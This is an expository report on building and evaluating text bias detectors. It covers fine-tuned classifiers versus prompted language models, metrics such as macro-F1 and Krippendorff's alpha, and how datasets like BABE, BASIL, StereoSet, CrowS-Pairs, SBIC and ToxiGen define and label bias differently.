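# Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models for detecting bias in text: how well they carry over between datasets that define bias differently

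## What bias detectors do and how they are tested

A bias detector is a program that takes a text, such as a sentence, a forum comment or a whole article, and outputs a judgment of whether it is biased. Some detectors output only a yes or no, while others also name the group targeted or mark the biased words. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) writes the task as a function, $y = \pi_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the text, $y$ is the verdict and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

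In this report, "bias" covers two fairly separate research areas. Social bias means stereotypes about groups of people, such as the claim that women cannot do mathematics, and hostility towards those groups. Media bias means slant in news writing. Researchers call it lexical bias when the slant comes from word choice, such as writing that a senator "whined" where "said" would do, and informational bias when it comes from the choice of which facts to report. Even within one area, datasets differ on which text counts as biased.

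Developers can use bias detectors to audit the web text on which they train general-purpose language models. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the EU AI Act and rules and proposals in China, Singapore and Brazil that call for checking such data for bias. There is too much text for people to check by hand, and reading large amounts of hateful text can harm them. Developers also run detectors on what their models write, to evaluate fairness or to moderate replies while a model is in use. News researchers want detectors to find slanted sentences in more text than human coders can cover.

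Detecting bias in a text is a different task from measuring whether a language model is biased, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The two tasks share datasets and are easy to confuse. CrowS-Pairs, for example, is a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. Researchers use it to measure a model's bias by checking which sentence the model rates as more probable. Majumdar and colleagues converted it for detection by keeping only the more stereotyped sentence of each pair and labelling it biased. They made similar conversions of StereoSet and BBQ, which were also built to test models.

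### Fine-tuning a classifier

The older way to build a detector starts from an encoder, a neural network that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the surrounding words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set the pattern in *BERT*. They first pre-trained the network on books and Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the words and word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the design but trained for longer and used over 160 gigabytes of text, including 63 million English news articles. Neither model's pre-training used bias labels.

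Fine-tuning then adds a small classification head. The software puts a special marker in front of every input, and the encoder's final vector for that marker, $C$, is used as a summary of the whole text. The head is a matrix $W$ with one row per label. Multiplying $C$ by $W$ gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the smaller BERT model, $C$ has 768 entries, so a head with two labels adds 1,536 numbers to a network that already has 110 million.

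Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the label that annotators chose for text $i$. If annotators labelled a sentence biased and the model gives "biased" a probability of 0.9, that sentence adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30, so the loss is highest when the model gives the annotators' label a low probability. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of texts, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, then repeats this with the next batch. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 and went through the training data three times, updating every weight in the network. Fine-tuning also includes less compute-intensive variants that freeze the pre-trained weights and train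 only the head and some small added matrices.

The trained classifier outputs the probability that a text is biased, and labels the text "biased" if that probability is above a chosen threshold. With two labels, picking the more probable one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold avoids some false alarms but misses more bias. Majumdar and colleagues gave their classifiers nine outputs, one for each characteristic, such as gender, religion or age, so the classifiers can mark a text as targeting several groups at once. A text that targets none counts as unbiased.

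This procedure does not include a definition of bias. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) note in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* that conventional classifiers convert label names into index numbers. In a bias detector, "biased" is therefore just class 1. Even if the dataset's makers gave their annotators a careful written definition, it affects the classifier only through the labels the annotators assigned. Training the same code on another dataset's labels will produce a different detector.

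### Prompting a language model

A prompted model gets its task in words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to show that a large language model can perform many tasks from a written instruction without any change to its weights. The paper calls this zero-shot when the prompt contains only the instruction, and few-shot when it also contains solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments). Bias researchers today mostly prompt instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow written requests.

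The prompt that Majumdar and colleagues used, for example, first tells the model to sort a text into one or more categories according to a policy. The policy covers nine categories of social bias. For each one, it gives a one-sentence definition, a list of what counts and a list of safe cases, such as text that discusses or challenges a stereotype. A tenth category is for unbiased text. The prompt then gives the text and ends with an instruction to reply only with category codes. A program searches the reply for those codes and marks it invalid if it finds none. The researchers set the model to return its most probable answer each time, which removes most of the randomness.

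The few-shot prompt included five or ten labelled texts, chosen from the training data for their similarity to the text being classified. The zero-shot prompt also contained at least one example, because its policy illustrates gender stereotypes with "The woman is cooking".

A user can ask a language model whether a text is biased without defining bias, and the answer then depends on whatever notion of bias the model acquired in training. Fan and colleagues tested the same language models with and without written rules for judging.

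"Zero-shot" also refers to a method based on natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) explains that the model classifies the hypothesis as true given the premise (entailment), false given the premise (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Yin and colleagues turned such models into general classifiers. They used the text to be classified as the premise and put each candidate label into a template to form a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports". The classifier assigns the label whose hypothesis scores highest for entailment.

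*Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) applied this method to news sentences, using the hypotheses "This example is biased" and "This example is not biased". Three of the four NLI models did about as well as guessing. Fahs et al. suggest, but did not test, that NLI models classify sentences by what they assert, which slanted wording often leaves unchanged.

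The two methods have little in common beyond the name. An NLI classifier is usually a small model fine-tuned only on entailment data, not on bias data. It takes no instructions, so a definition can only go in the hypothesis, where Yin and colleagues tried dictionary definitions. A poor NLI result is therefore weak evidence about prompted models, and Fahs and colleagues note that they did not test prompted models. *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners* (2021) treats the two methods as separate baselines, which is sensible. From here on, "zero-shot" alone means prompting an instruction-tuned model without labelled examples.

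### Counting the errors

Researchers score a detector by running it on texts that annotators have already labelled and counting four outcomes. The base rate is the share of texts labelled biased. For example, if annotators labelled 200 of 1,000 test sentences biased, the base rate is 20%.

| Annotators' label | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 150 | 50 | 200 |
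| Unbiased | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that annotators labelled biased, 150 of 250, or 0.60. Recall is the share of biased texts that the detector flagged, 150 of 200, or 0.75. The false negative rate is the share of biased texts that the detector missed, 50 of 200, or 0.25. The false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that the detector flagged, 100 of 800, or 0.125. All four measures treat the annotators' labels as correct. A "false positive" is a text that the detector flagged but the annotators labelled unbiased, and under another dataset's rules the detector might have been right.

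F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

That is the F1 for the biased class. For the unbiased class, precision is 700 of 750, recall is 700 of 800, and F1 is about 0.90. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.78. Unlike accuracy, it gives the rarer class as much weight as the common one. A detector that never flags anything would be right on 80% of these sentences, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

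Published scores with the same name may be calculated differently. By default, scikit-learn's widely used *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* function returns the F1 of the positive class alone, so a bare "F1" often leaves out how the detector did on unbiased text. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use for "macro-F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The results differ by less than 0.01 in the example, but the difference can approach 0.5 for a detector whose errors are mostly in one direction. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula. Majumdar and colleagues use another variant, which averages over the nine targeted characteristics instead of over "biased" and "unbiased".

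A detector can also have a high F1 and still raise many false alarms. In the same study, the prompted model GLM-4-9B, given five examples, reached an F1 of 0.87 on the biased class while flagging 77% of the unbiased texts. Its F1 stayed high because it missed only 2% of the biased texts, which made up around 70% of the data. Someone auditing a corpus with that detector would throw out most of the harmless text, including people's ordinary remarks about their own identity. Because the share of biased texts affects F1, differences in that share matter a good deal when comparing scores across datasets.

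### Home tests and cross-dataset tests

A classifier with millions of adjustable weights can partly memorise its training texts, so researchers test it on labelled texts kept out of training. Fahs and colleagues did this with BABE, a set of 3,700 sentences from US news outlets that trained experts labelled as biased or not. They held back 20% of the sentences for testing and used a tenth of the rest to decide when to stop training. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored a macro-F1 of 0.85 on the test sentences. Because this classifier was trained on part of BABE, BABE is its home dataset and 0.85 is its home score.

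A home test shows whether the classifier can handle new sentences from the same outlets and topics as the training sentences, labelled by the same annotators under the same rules. A cross-dataset test scores the detector on a dataset it was not trained on, so all of these conditions change at once. Fahs and colleagues ran their BABE classifiers, with no further training, on BASIL, a set of 300 news articles annotated for both lexical and informational bias. RoBERTa's score fell by 0.15 to 0.70. This difference between the home score and the score on the other dataset is the transfer gap, and it was as large as 0.21 for the other three fine-tuned models. The drop can be even larger for social bias detectors. Fan and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. It correctly classified 90% of the ToxiGen texts, but between 41%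 and 60% of the texts in four other datasets.

A test can use many datasets without being cross-dataset. Majumdar and colleagues pooled twelve datasets before dividing the pool into training and test parts, so their fine-tuned classifiers had trained on examples from every dataset in the test. They removed 3,657 test texts that closely resembled training texts, which makes the test stricter, but it is still a home test.

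Prompted models fit this scheme less neatly. Without labelled examples in the prompt, they have no home dataset, so every test is in a sense a cross-dataset test. If the prompt includes examples from the training part of the dataset under test, as in Majumdar and colleagues' few-shot runs, the model gets some of the advantage that a fine-tuned classifier has on its home dataset. The web text used to train the model may also have included a public test set. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this and found little effect on most datasets, but they withheld or flagged results on a few where it might have inflated the score.

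They also warned that a fine-tuned model's benchmark score may exaggerate how well it performs the underlying task. The warning matters especially for bias detection, which may not be a single task. RoBERTa's 0.85 measures agreement with BABE's experts on the kind of sentences BABE contains. Someone who wants to audit a corpus or check a newspaper has different text, and perhaps a different idea of what bias is, and needs to know how well that score predicts agreement with other labels.

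## How datasets decide what counts as bias

A dataset's builders decide what its labels mean before any training begins. Their annotation scheme includes the written definition of bias, the set of labels, the unit of text that receives a label, the kind of text used as "not biased" examples, the annotators, and the rule for combining their votes. In their survey of such resources, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that inconsistent definitions can obscure which biases a dataset captures.

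### Definitions and labels

BABE and BASIL both contain US news, but their makers defined bias differently. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) limits BABE to lexical bias. Annotators marked the words that caused the bias, then labelled the sentence biased or non-biased. They recorded separately whether each sentence was opinionated, factual or mixed, so an opinion does not automatically count as bias.

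In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) built BASIL from 100 news events, with one article each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post for every event. They marked lexical bias as well as informational bias, which they define as a sentence or clause that brings in tangential, speculative or background information to sway readers' opinion of someone in the story. Informational bias, which BABE does not label, was more common, with 1,249 marked passages against 478 for lexical bias.

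Definitions of social bias vary even more. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gave crowdworkers a term such as a profession or a religion and asked for a stereotype of that group, an anti-stereotype and something unrelated. The stereotypes did not have to be hostile, and a sentiment classifier labelled 59% of them "positive", a class that also included neutral sentences. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, one disadvantaged in the United States and the other advantaged. *RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) counts only negative stereotypes as bias.

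Other researchers started from offence or hate. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which labels whether a post could be considered "offensive to anyone", what its author intended, which group it targets and what it implies about that group. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half benign. They compare ToxiGen with earlier collections such as the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab labelled for hate speech.

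Two recent datasets have broader label sets. *Responsible AI in NLP* (Powers, Raza and colleagues, 2024) tags individual words in the GUS dataset for generalisation, unfairness and stereotype, and a word can have several tags. In "All teenagers are lazy", "teenagers" gets the generalisation tag and "lazy" the unfairness tag. *BEADS* (Raza, Rahman and Zhang, 2024) defines bias as language that is discriminatory, offensive, hateful or harmful towards social groups, and applies that definition to 50,000 texts from news and social media.

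| Dataset | What the label marks | Unit | "Not biased" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABE | Slanted word choice | Sentence, plus biased words | Neutral news sentences on the same controversial topics |
| BASIL | Slant through wording or through choice of facts | Passage within an article | The rest of the article |
| StereoSet | Stereotype of a gender, profession, race or religion | One sentence, or two in sequence | An anti-stereotype and an unrelated text |
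| CrowS-Pairs | The more stereotyping of two sentences | Sentence pair | Usually the same sentence about an advantaged group |
| RedditBias | Negative stereotype | Comment, plus a short excerpt | Comments with the same group and stereotype words |
| SBIC | Offence, intent, target group, implied statement | Post | Inoffensive posts from the same sources |
| ToxiGen | Toxic statement about a minority group | Statement | Benign statements about the same groups |
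| Gab Hate Corpus | Hate speech | Post | Other posts from Gab |
| GUS | Generalisation, unfairness, stereotype | Word | Words outside any tagged passage |
| BEADs | Discriminatory, offensive, hateful or harmful language | Whole text, plus biased phrases | Other texts from the same mix of sources |

### Toxic, hateful, offensive, biased

The labels in this table overlap. Fortuna and colleagues (2020) showed that hate speech researchers use "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" inconsistently from one dataset to the next. Majumdar and colleagues cite that finding as a reason that results on different datasets, taken together, do not show clearly what a model can do.

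Datasets sometimes use different words for the same material. SBIC's "offensiveness" includes rudeness, disrespect and toxicity, while "unfairness" in GUS includes offensive language. Hartvigsen and colleagues list ToxiGen's toxic statements in the same column as other datasets' hate speech. In their human check, annotators considered about 95% of the toxic examples to be hate speech, so the two terms cover nearly the same examples there. In SBIC, however, a post can be offensive without targeting a group. One example post calls somebody a moron and is labeled "offensive" and "no group targeted". A developer who reads "offensive" as "biased" would therefore train a detector to flag personal insults.

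Some datasets also reuse texts from earlier ones and label them again. For SBIC, Sap and colleagues took 16,688 tweets from three earlier collections of abusive or hateful language and asked annotators their own questions about them. Raza and colleagues later took 8,000 texts from SBIC, discarded the labels and applied their own definition. The same tweet may therefore be labelled "abusive" in one dataset, "offensive" in another and "biased" in a third.

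### Stereotype, anti-stereotype and bias

Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, argue that earlier datasets confuse stereotypes with the use of stereotypes to judge people. They represent a stereotype as four parts, $(T, R, A, C)$: a target group, a relation, an attribute and the community that holds the belief. For "Entrepreneurs are ambitious", these are "entrepreneurs", "are", "ambitious" and the United States. The relation is needed because changing "love" to "hate" can reverse a stereotype while the group and the attribute stay the same.

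In their terminology, a stereotype is an overgeneralisation about a social group that most of a society endorses. An anti-stereotype is an overgeneralisation that the society would not expect, such as "Football players are weak". Stereotypical bias means applying a stereotype to particular people, as when the stereotype "Women are good listeners" becomes "Maria will listen, she's a woman". "Bias" on its own covers any prejudice for or against a person or group, whether or not it involves a stereotype. Statements about a group that do not overgeneralise count as neutral information even when they are false.

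These definitions separate cases that a yes-or-no label does not distinguish, but they also make the label depend on facts outside the text, because an annotator has to know what most people in a given society believe. Nadeem et al. and Nangia et al. both restricted their crowdworkers to the United States, so their labels reflect American beliefs. The category "bias" is also very broad in practice. One example that Shejole and Bhattacharyya give to prompted models is "They are very hard working", labelled as bias because it expresses an opinion about some people. The same sentence would not count as bias under RedditBias's definition, which requires a negative stereotype.

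### The unit of text and the contrast class

How much text annotators judge can change the label. Annotators for RedditBias judged each comment both as a whole and as an excerpt containing the group's name and up to seven words on either side. A comment that reports someone else's prejudice may be harmless as a whole, even though the excerpt reads as a prejudiced claim. For race, annotators found fewer biased excerpts than biased comments (1,270 versus 2,620), but for bias against Jewish people they found slightly more (1,196 versus 1,099).

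BASIL's annotators used much more context. They read all three articles on an event together, without knowing the outlets, and compared the articles when they disagreed about a detail. If another outlet had also reported the detail, they usually treated it as relevant background. A classifier that receives one sentence at a time cannot make that comparison. Spinde and colleagues collected isolated sentences for BABE because they considered bias by word choice rarely dependent on the surrounding text. That approach is reasonable for their definition but would not work for informational bias.

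Almost half of the informational bias labeled in BASIL is inside quotation marks, because Fan, White and colleagues hold that an outlet can express its opinion through the quotes it selects. An annotator who thinks a newspaper is not responsible for the statements it quotes would label those passages differently.

Each CrowS-Pairs label identifies the more stereotyping sentence in a pair but doesn't establish whether the other sentence is acceptable. In about 15% of the pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group violates a stereotype, so the sentence about the advantaged group is the more stereotyping one.

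Training also depends on the texts labelled "not biased". Barikeri and colleagues found their comments by searching for a group's name together with a stereotype word, so biased and unbiased comments both contain these words and a classifier has to use something else to separate them. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that over 93% of mentions of Jewish people in SBIC are in toxic posts, which makes the group's name alone a strong clue to the label. They avoided this in ToxiGen by generating equal numbers of toxic and benign statements for each group. Shejole and Bhattacharyya added facts about groups from Wikipedia, along with false versions of the same facts, because StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain no neutral statements about the groups they cover.

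The way researchers collect texts also sets a dataset's base rate, so the rates below do not estimate how common bias is in ordinary text. Sap and colleagues drew heavily on offensive joke forums and white-supremacist sites, and 44.8% of SBIC's annotations are "offensive". In the Gab Hate Corpus, hate speech makes up 9.1% of posts. For BABE, researchers deliberately picked sentences with a good chance of being biased, and 49% were. In BASIL, whose annotators worked through whole articles, only 448 of 7,984 sentences (about 6%) contain lexical bias.

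### Who labels, and whose view counts

BABE allows an unusually clean comparison of crowdworkers and trained annotators. Its first 1,700 sentences come from an older dataset, MBIC, in which ten crowdworkers judged each sentence. Spinde and colleagues gave the same sentences and the same general instructions to eight annotators they had trained. The crowdworkers labelled 59.88% of the sentences biased and the trained annotators 43.88%, a difference of 272 sentences, although the trained annotators were tied on some of them.

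The trained annotators, whom the paper calls experts, were master's students. They followed more detailed guidelines than the crowdworkers and met weekly for their first three weeks to discuss their labels. The researchers kept a label only if the annotator could justify it, and discarded all of one annotator's work. BABE's lead author concluded in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) that crowdworkers struggle to understand media bias even with detailed instructions. The trained annotators agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did. But the training was meant to bring them to a shared view, so their agreement shows that the training worked, not that the crowd's broader idea of bias was mistaken.

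Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which ask annotators to apply a single view of what counts, from descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own views. Under a prescriptive scheme, disagreement is an error or a gap in the guidelines, while under a descriptive scheme it shows how readers differ. BABE and BASIL are clearly prescriptive. In BASIL, for instance, discussion helped a liberal annotator see that a politician's support for an anti-abortion law was not negative bias merely because the annotator disliked the law. ToxiGen's human ratings are closer to descriptive, since annotators rated how harmful each statement seemed to them.

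SBIC is harder to classify. Its annotators judged whether a post could offend "anyone", which is a low bar. Sap and colleagues chose this wording because earlier work had found that it catches more offensive posts. But most of the annotators were white (82%), and all lived in the United States or Canada.

Language models now do some of the labelling. ToxiGen labels a statement "toxic" if GPT-3 wrote it in response to a prompt containing toxic examples. Hartvigsen and colleagues had annotators check these labels on statements from 125 prompts. When GPT-3 generated text in the ordinary way, annotators agreed with the label for 95% of the benign statements but only 68% of the toxic ones. When the researchers steered GPT-3 to fool an existing toxicity classifier, agreement on the toxic statements fell to 40%. Although only about 5% of ToxiGen comes from steered generation, roughly a third of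 the statements labelled toxic may not seem toxic to a human reader.

For GUS, a language model wrote the sentences, GPT-4o proposed tags and people corrected them. For BEADs, GPT-4 labelled the texts first and a panel of twelve experts reviewed the labels. Reviewing a model's labels is much cheaper than labelling from scratch, but a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it where an independent annotator would have chosen another.

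| Dataset | Who decides | How judgments become a label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABE | Five trained students | Majority | Alpha 0.40 |
| MBIC | Ten crowdworkers | Majority | Alpha 0.21 |
| BASIL | Two annotators | Discussion | F1 0.34 (informational), 0.14 (lexical) |
| StereoSet | A crowdworker writes, five check | At least three of five | 83% of items kept |
| CrowS-Pairs | A crowdworker writes, five check | At least three of six, counting the writer | 80.9% average agreement on validity |
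| RedditBias | One of three annotators | Single judgment | Alpha 0.65 (comments), 0.67 (excerpts) |
| SBIC | Three crowdworkers | Three judgments, from which users can take a majority | Alpha 0.51 (offensiveness) |
| ToxiGen | The prompt, with three crowdworkers checking 792 statements | Prompt label, with ratings as a check | Alpha 0.64 |
| GUS | GPT-4o, then human reviewers | Correction, discussion, senior decision | Alpha 0.78 (words) |
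| BEADs | GPT-4, then expert reviewers | Review and consensus | None reported |

### What agreement figures mean

Most of these figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if they assigned the same labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random labelling gives about 0. Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. SBIC's annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether the author of a post belonged to the group it targeted, yet alpha was only 0.17, because nearly every answer was "no" and they would have agreed most of the time by chance.

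About half of the sentences in BABE are biased, so annotators labelling at random would disagree on about half of them, which makes $D_e$ roughly 0.5. An alpha of 0.40 then means that $D_o$ is about 0.3, so two of the trained annotators would disagree on about three sentences in ten.

This limits the score of any detector, because the "correct" answer comes from a vote that another panel might have decided differently. The limit depends on how the disagreements are spread across sentences. If all sentences are equally difficult and the annotators vote independently, each annotator would pick the better-supported label about 82% of the time. A majority of five would pick it about 95% of the time, so a detector that always gave that label would score about 95%. If instead 40% of the sentences are clear to everybody and annotators are equally likely to choose either label for the other 60%,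 two annotators would still disagree 30% of the time, but the best possible detector would average only 70%.

Fahs and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 0.85 on BABE, which makes the pessimistic case unlikely, so the highest achievable score is probably between 0.85 and 0.95. Part of the 0.85 may come from learning the habits of BABE's five annotators, which would not help the classifier on other datasets.

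For the BASIL dataset, Fan, White and colleagues compared each annotator's first attempt with the labels that the two annotators later agreed on. The F1 was 0.70 for informational bias and 0.56 for lexical bias, even though the same annotators helped decide the final labels. A detector with an F1 of 0.6 on lexical bias would therefore match the final labels better than the annotators' own first attempts did.

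These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the datasets because agreement depends partly on which texts were labeled and how. GUS's 0.78 is almost twice BABE's 0.40, but GUS consists of short sentences that a language model wrote on request, often to contain a stereotype. If the annotators in the agreement check also started from GPT-4o's suggestions, some of their agreement comes from those shared suggestions. SBIC's crowdworkers, with an alpha of 0.51, agreed more than BABE's trained annotators did. This is probably because SBIC's mixture of hate-forum posts and ordinary tweets contains many easy cases, while BABE's sentences all come from news articles on controversial topics.

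### Faults in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Annotators can also agree on an item that is badly made. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) lists faults in several fairness datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Shejole and Bhattacharyya, who build on that list, name grammatical mistakes, confusions between words that sound alike, and items that mix two stereotypes. One StereoSet item, which describes a painter from Spain as moody and creative, is labelled as testing a stereotype about Spain, but it could just as well be about painters. Shejole and Bhattacharyya also repeat the more basic criticism that the datasets do not tie their stereotypes to any harm or offence.

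Shejole and Bhattacharyya found further problems in StereoSet. Some items describe a country rather than its people, such as one that calls Afghanistan war-torn. Others misidentify their target, such as an item filed under religion that begins by calling "Brahmin" a country in the Middle East.

The examples Nangia and colleagues use to introduce CrowS-Pairs have similar weaknesses. One pair contrasts mentally ill people with white people, so it compares a disability with a race, and another refers to people "from the Canada". Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers check samples from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, against 62% for StereoSet. This supports their claim that CrowS-Pairs is the more reliable of the two, but one in five of the sampled CrowS-Pairs examples still failed, even though crowdworkers had approved them earlier.

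Neither team meant its dataset for training. Nangia and colleagues released only test data, and Nadeem and colleagues deliberately provided no training set. When a developer tests a language model, one faulty item has a limited effect on a score averaged over more than a thousand items. But if a developer converts the dataset to train a detector, that item becomes a wrong example for the detector to learn from.

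### Two sentences under four schemes

Bias labels can differ between datasets even when nobody has made a mistake. This could happen with two invented sentences, "Women are good listeners" and, as if from a news report, "The mayor, whose brother owns a building firm, opened the new library on Monday."

| Scheme | "Women are good listeners." | "The mayor, whose brother owns a building firm, …" |
|---|---|---|
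| BABE | Non-biased: no slanted wording | Non-biased: no slanted wording |
| BASIL | No bias: not aimed at anyone in a news story | Informational bias, if the brother's firm has no bearing on the opening |
| RedditBias | Not biased: the stereotype is not negative | Not biased: no stereotype of a group |
| GUS | Generalisation ("Women") and stereotype (the whole claim) | No tags |

Each label follows from its scheme's own definition, so a careful annotator would have no reason to change it. The BABE and RedditBias labels match here for unrelated reasons, and small edits would make them differ. If the sentence said the mayor "finally bothered to open" the library, it would become biased under BABE's rules but stay unbiased under RedditBias's. The BASIL label could change without any edit, because annotators would probably decide that the brother was part of the story if the other two outlets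 also mentioned him.

The label disagreement rate between two schemes is the share of texts they would label differently. BASIL and GUS disagree on both of these sentences, and BABE disagrees with each of them on one. A detector that has learned one scheme perfectly will have an error rate equal to the disagreement rate when tested against the other. This rate can be large on real text. MBIC's 1,700 sentences have labels from both a crowd and trained annotators, and a detector that copied the crowd's labels perfectly would still flag at least 272 sentences that the trained annotators had not labelled biased.

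## Converting labels and comparing scores between datasets

To score one detector on several datasets, researchers first have to turn every item into a standalone text and give it a label from one common set. Majumdar and colleagues describe most of these conversions individually in the paper on their twelve-dataset benchmark. They chose English datasets that differ in the groups and kinds of harm they cover, and ended up with 46,781 texts. Some of the original datasets consist of questions, sentence pairs or harm ratings, so converting them required deciding what to use as the text and at what point to label it "biased".

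### Turning twelve datasets into one

| Source | Labelled biased | Labelled unbiased | Lost in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Story plus stereotyped answer | Story plus answer that defies the stereotype | Stories that leave the answer open |
| StereoSet | Context plus stereotype | Context plus anti-stereotype | The unrelated sentence |
| CrowS-Pairs | The more stereotyping sentence | None | The comparison within the pair |
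| HateXplain | Posts offensive or hateful towards a group | "Normal" posts | The difference between offence and hate |
| ImplicitHate | Hateful posts with a known demographic target | None | Hate aimed at political beliefs or occupations |
| SBIC | Posts about a group that most annotators found offensive | None | Inoffensive posts and personal insults |
| ToxiGen | Statements that people rated 4 or 5 for harm, out of 5 | Statements rated lower | Statements that nobody rated |

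BBQ needed the most work to convert. Each item has a short story, a question about it and possible answers. Majumdar and colleagues kept only the stories that contain enough information to answer the question, and added the answer as a final sentence. In one of their examples, a Muslim student goes to a party to pick up drunk women. The answer is that he probably harassed one, and the label is "biased". In another, an atheist plans separate bedrooms for each of his wives while a Mormon prepares to marry a long-time partner. The answer is that the atheist had several wives, and the label is "unbiased".

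Both answers are unflattering and follow from their stories, so the label depends on whether the behaviour matches a stereotype of the particular group in the story. An annotator who objected to any unflattering story about a religious group might call both texts biased, while one who saw no bias in repeating what a story establishes would call both unbiased.

*CEB* (2024), an earlier fairness benchmark, uses BBQ differently. It starts with BBQ stories that leave the answer open. GPT-4 picked the more stereotypical of two answers and then wrote two new sentences, one stereotypical and one neutral. Two papers can therefore both report a score "on BBQ" even though they tested their detectors on different texts and counted different kinds of text as unbiased.

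Majumdar and colleagues dropped the less stereotyping sentence of each CrowS-Pairs pair because it may still be biased. The reason is sensible, but dropping the sentence changes the meaning of the remaining sentence's label from "more stereotyping than the other sentence" to "biased".

The SBIC conversion removes some useful hard cases. Majumdar and colleagues kept only posts that target a group, so the test has no personal insults with which to measure whether a detector can distinguish rudeness from social bias. Merging the offensive and hateful posts in HateXplain has a similar effect, because the merged label can't be used to measure whether a detector confuses offence with hate.

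Researchers must also choose a cut-off when a dataset has graded ratings. In ToxiGen, a borderline rating of 3 counts as unbiased. *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduces a moderation tool for 17 languages, counts texts in the RTP-LX dataset as unsafe if their toxicity rating is above 1. A lower cut-off raises the base rate and adds milder texts to the positive class. For two other datasets without suitable labels, *PolyGuard* used GPT-4o to label the texts twice, with the prompts of two existing moderation models, and kept both sets of labels because they differed depending on the prompt. Keeping both sets is more honest than picking one, but it gives the same detector two scores on the same texts.

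The benchmark also records which group a text targets, but the source datasets categorize these groups differently. StereoSet puts bias against Arabs under race, and RedditBias puts it under religion. Majumdar and colleagues assigned it to race and kept religion for texts that mention religion explicitly. They count bias against Jewish people as both race and religion, bias against Mexicans as nationality, and bias against transgender people as gender. These rules make the categories consistent without affecting the yes-or-no label. But a detector that labels a RedditBias comment about Arabs "religion" is marked wrong, even though that is RedditBias's own label.

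Finally, the researchers pooled all the texts and used 53% for training and 47% for testing. RedditBias supplies 9,087 of the texts, while Winogender, a set of sentences about gender and occupations, supplies only 240. A single score on the pool therefore mostly reflects performance on a few large datasets.

### Datasets with no unbiased texts

Three of the converted datasets (CrowS-Pairs, ImplicitHate and SBIC) contain no unbiased texts, as the table and the paper's own overview of the benchmark both show. Together they hold 9,397 texts, a fifth of the benchmark.

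A detector cannot raise a false alarm on such a dataset. Its precision is always 1, so F1 depends only on recall, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

A program that flags every text without reading it has a recall of 1 and therefore an F1 of 1, the highest possible score.

This makes the benchmark's separate scores for each dataset hard to compare. Prompted with ten examples, Llama-3.1-70B has an F1 of 0.99 on ImplicitHate, 0.98 on SBIC and 0.95 on CrowS-Pairs, but 0.80 on RedditBias and 0.76 on StereoSet. Of these five datasets, only RedditBias and StereoSet have scores that false alarms can lower, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles implicit hate far better than stereotypes.

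The formula also makes low recall look better than it is. Llama Guard-3-8B, a model tuned for moderating AI systems, scores 0.50 on CrowS-Pairs in the same setting, which means it found only about a third of the stereotypes.

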